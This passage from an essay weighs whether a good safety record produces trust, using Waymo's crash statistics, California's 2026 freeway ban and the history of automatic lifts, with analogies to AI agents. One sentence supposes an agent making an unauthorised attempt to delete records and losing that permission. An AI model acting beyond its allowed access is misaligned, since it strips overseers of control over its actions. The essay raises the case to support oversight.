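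The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, made an independent comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which required its researchers to judge each one. They found 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

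The overall result supports Waymo's claim, but results varied by city. Waymo's cars had 76% fewer such crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies, because American rules require them to report crashes but not miles driven. Reports of AI agents' failures also lack a measure of how much the agents were used.

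The record also has gaps where the most serious failures might occur. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths alone, and its published comparison leaves out freeways. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars have driven only on urban roads that Waymo had mapped in advance.

Waymo's freeway service showed why such gaps matter in 2026. According to Sataua, Waymo paused the service in May after problems at construction zones, made corrections and gradually resumed from late July. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure near San Francisco. In another incident, a Waymo car tried to get around police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt, but on November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard" and banned them. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway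 rides in all its markets.

The ban is consistent with an excellent record on city streets. Littlewood and Strigini had warned that reliability in one environment does not carry over to another, and that testers need a long run without failures before they can trust a repair. The ban also shows why a licensing authority is useful alongside a developer's statistics. The authority could act on three cars in a closed lane without waiting for enough crashes to calculate a rate. A company could similarly withdraw an agent's permission to delete records after one unauthorised attempt, even if the attempt did no damage.

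Waymo's cars can also contact remote staff for more information about an unusual situation. The overnight agent would have nobody to ask, so the company would have to give less weight to any record the agent earned while someone was available to help.

### Does a good record produce trust?

Waymo's passengers take more than half a million rides a week, according to the company. This is good evidence that many people will rely on a machine with a good record, but not that the record persuaded them. Most passengers have probably never seen the crash statistics. They may have heard from friends, taken one uneventful ride, or wanted to avoid talking to a driver. The number of rides also doesn't measure how many people refuse to get in. To find out whether the record matters, researchers could show it to some people and not to others, then offer everyone the same ride.

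Reimer doubts that being safer than people will be enough. He expects the public to want automated vehicles to be "magnitudes safer" as they spread, and he thinks companies would earn more trust by being open about the technology's limits and the people who support it. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of American road safety officials, similarly says in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless but quietly accept the deaths human drivers cause. Both are experts' impressions of public opinion, but they fit the experiments on algorithm aversion and the Quinnipiac poll about medical scans.

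Holding machines to a higher standard is sometimes rational, because one defect in a widely used agent could affect thousands of companies. A passenger may also prefer a driver who would be hurt in the same crash. But if a company knew that its night-shift engineer caused two outages a year and had good evidence that an agent would cause one, keeping the engineer on that shift until an agent could limit outages to one a century would mean an extra outage every year.

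Lifts without operators are a popular example of people learning to trust a machine, but technology slowed their adoption, and fear may have too. Push-button lifts had carried people in private houses and small apartment buildings since the 1890s, while equipment that could manage a group of lifts in a busy office tower without operators arrived only around 1950. In the usual story, passengers were too frightened to ride alone until New York's lift operators went on strike in 1945, after which building owners switched to automatic lifts and added reassuring features such as emergency telephones. The strike made depending on operators look more expensive, but it provided no new evidence about how safe automatic lifts were.

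Passengers in automatic lifts also had a brake that did not depend on the controls and would stop the lift from falling if its rope broke. Elisha Otis had demonstrated such a brake in the 1850s, decades before the first push-button lift, and it still protected passengers when there was no operator.
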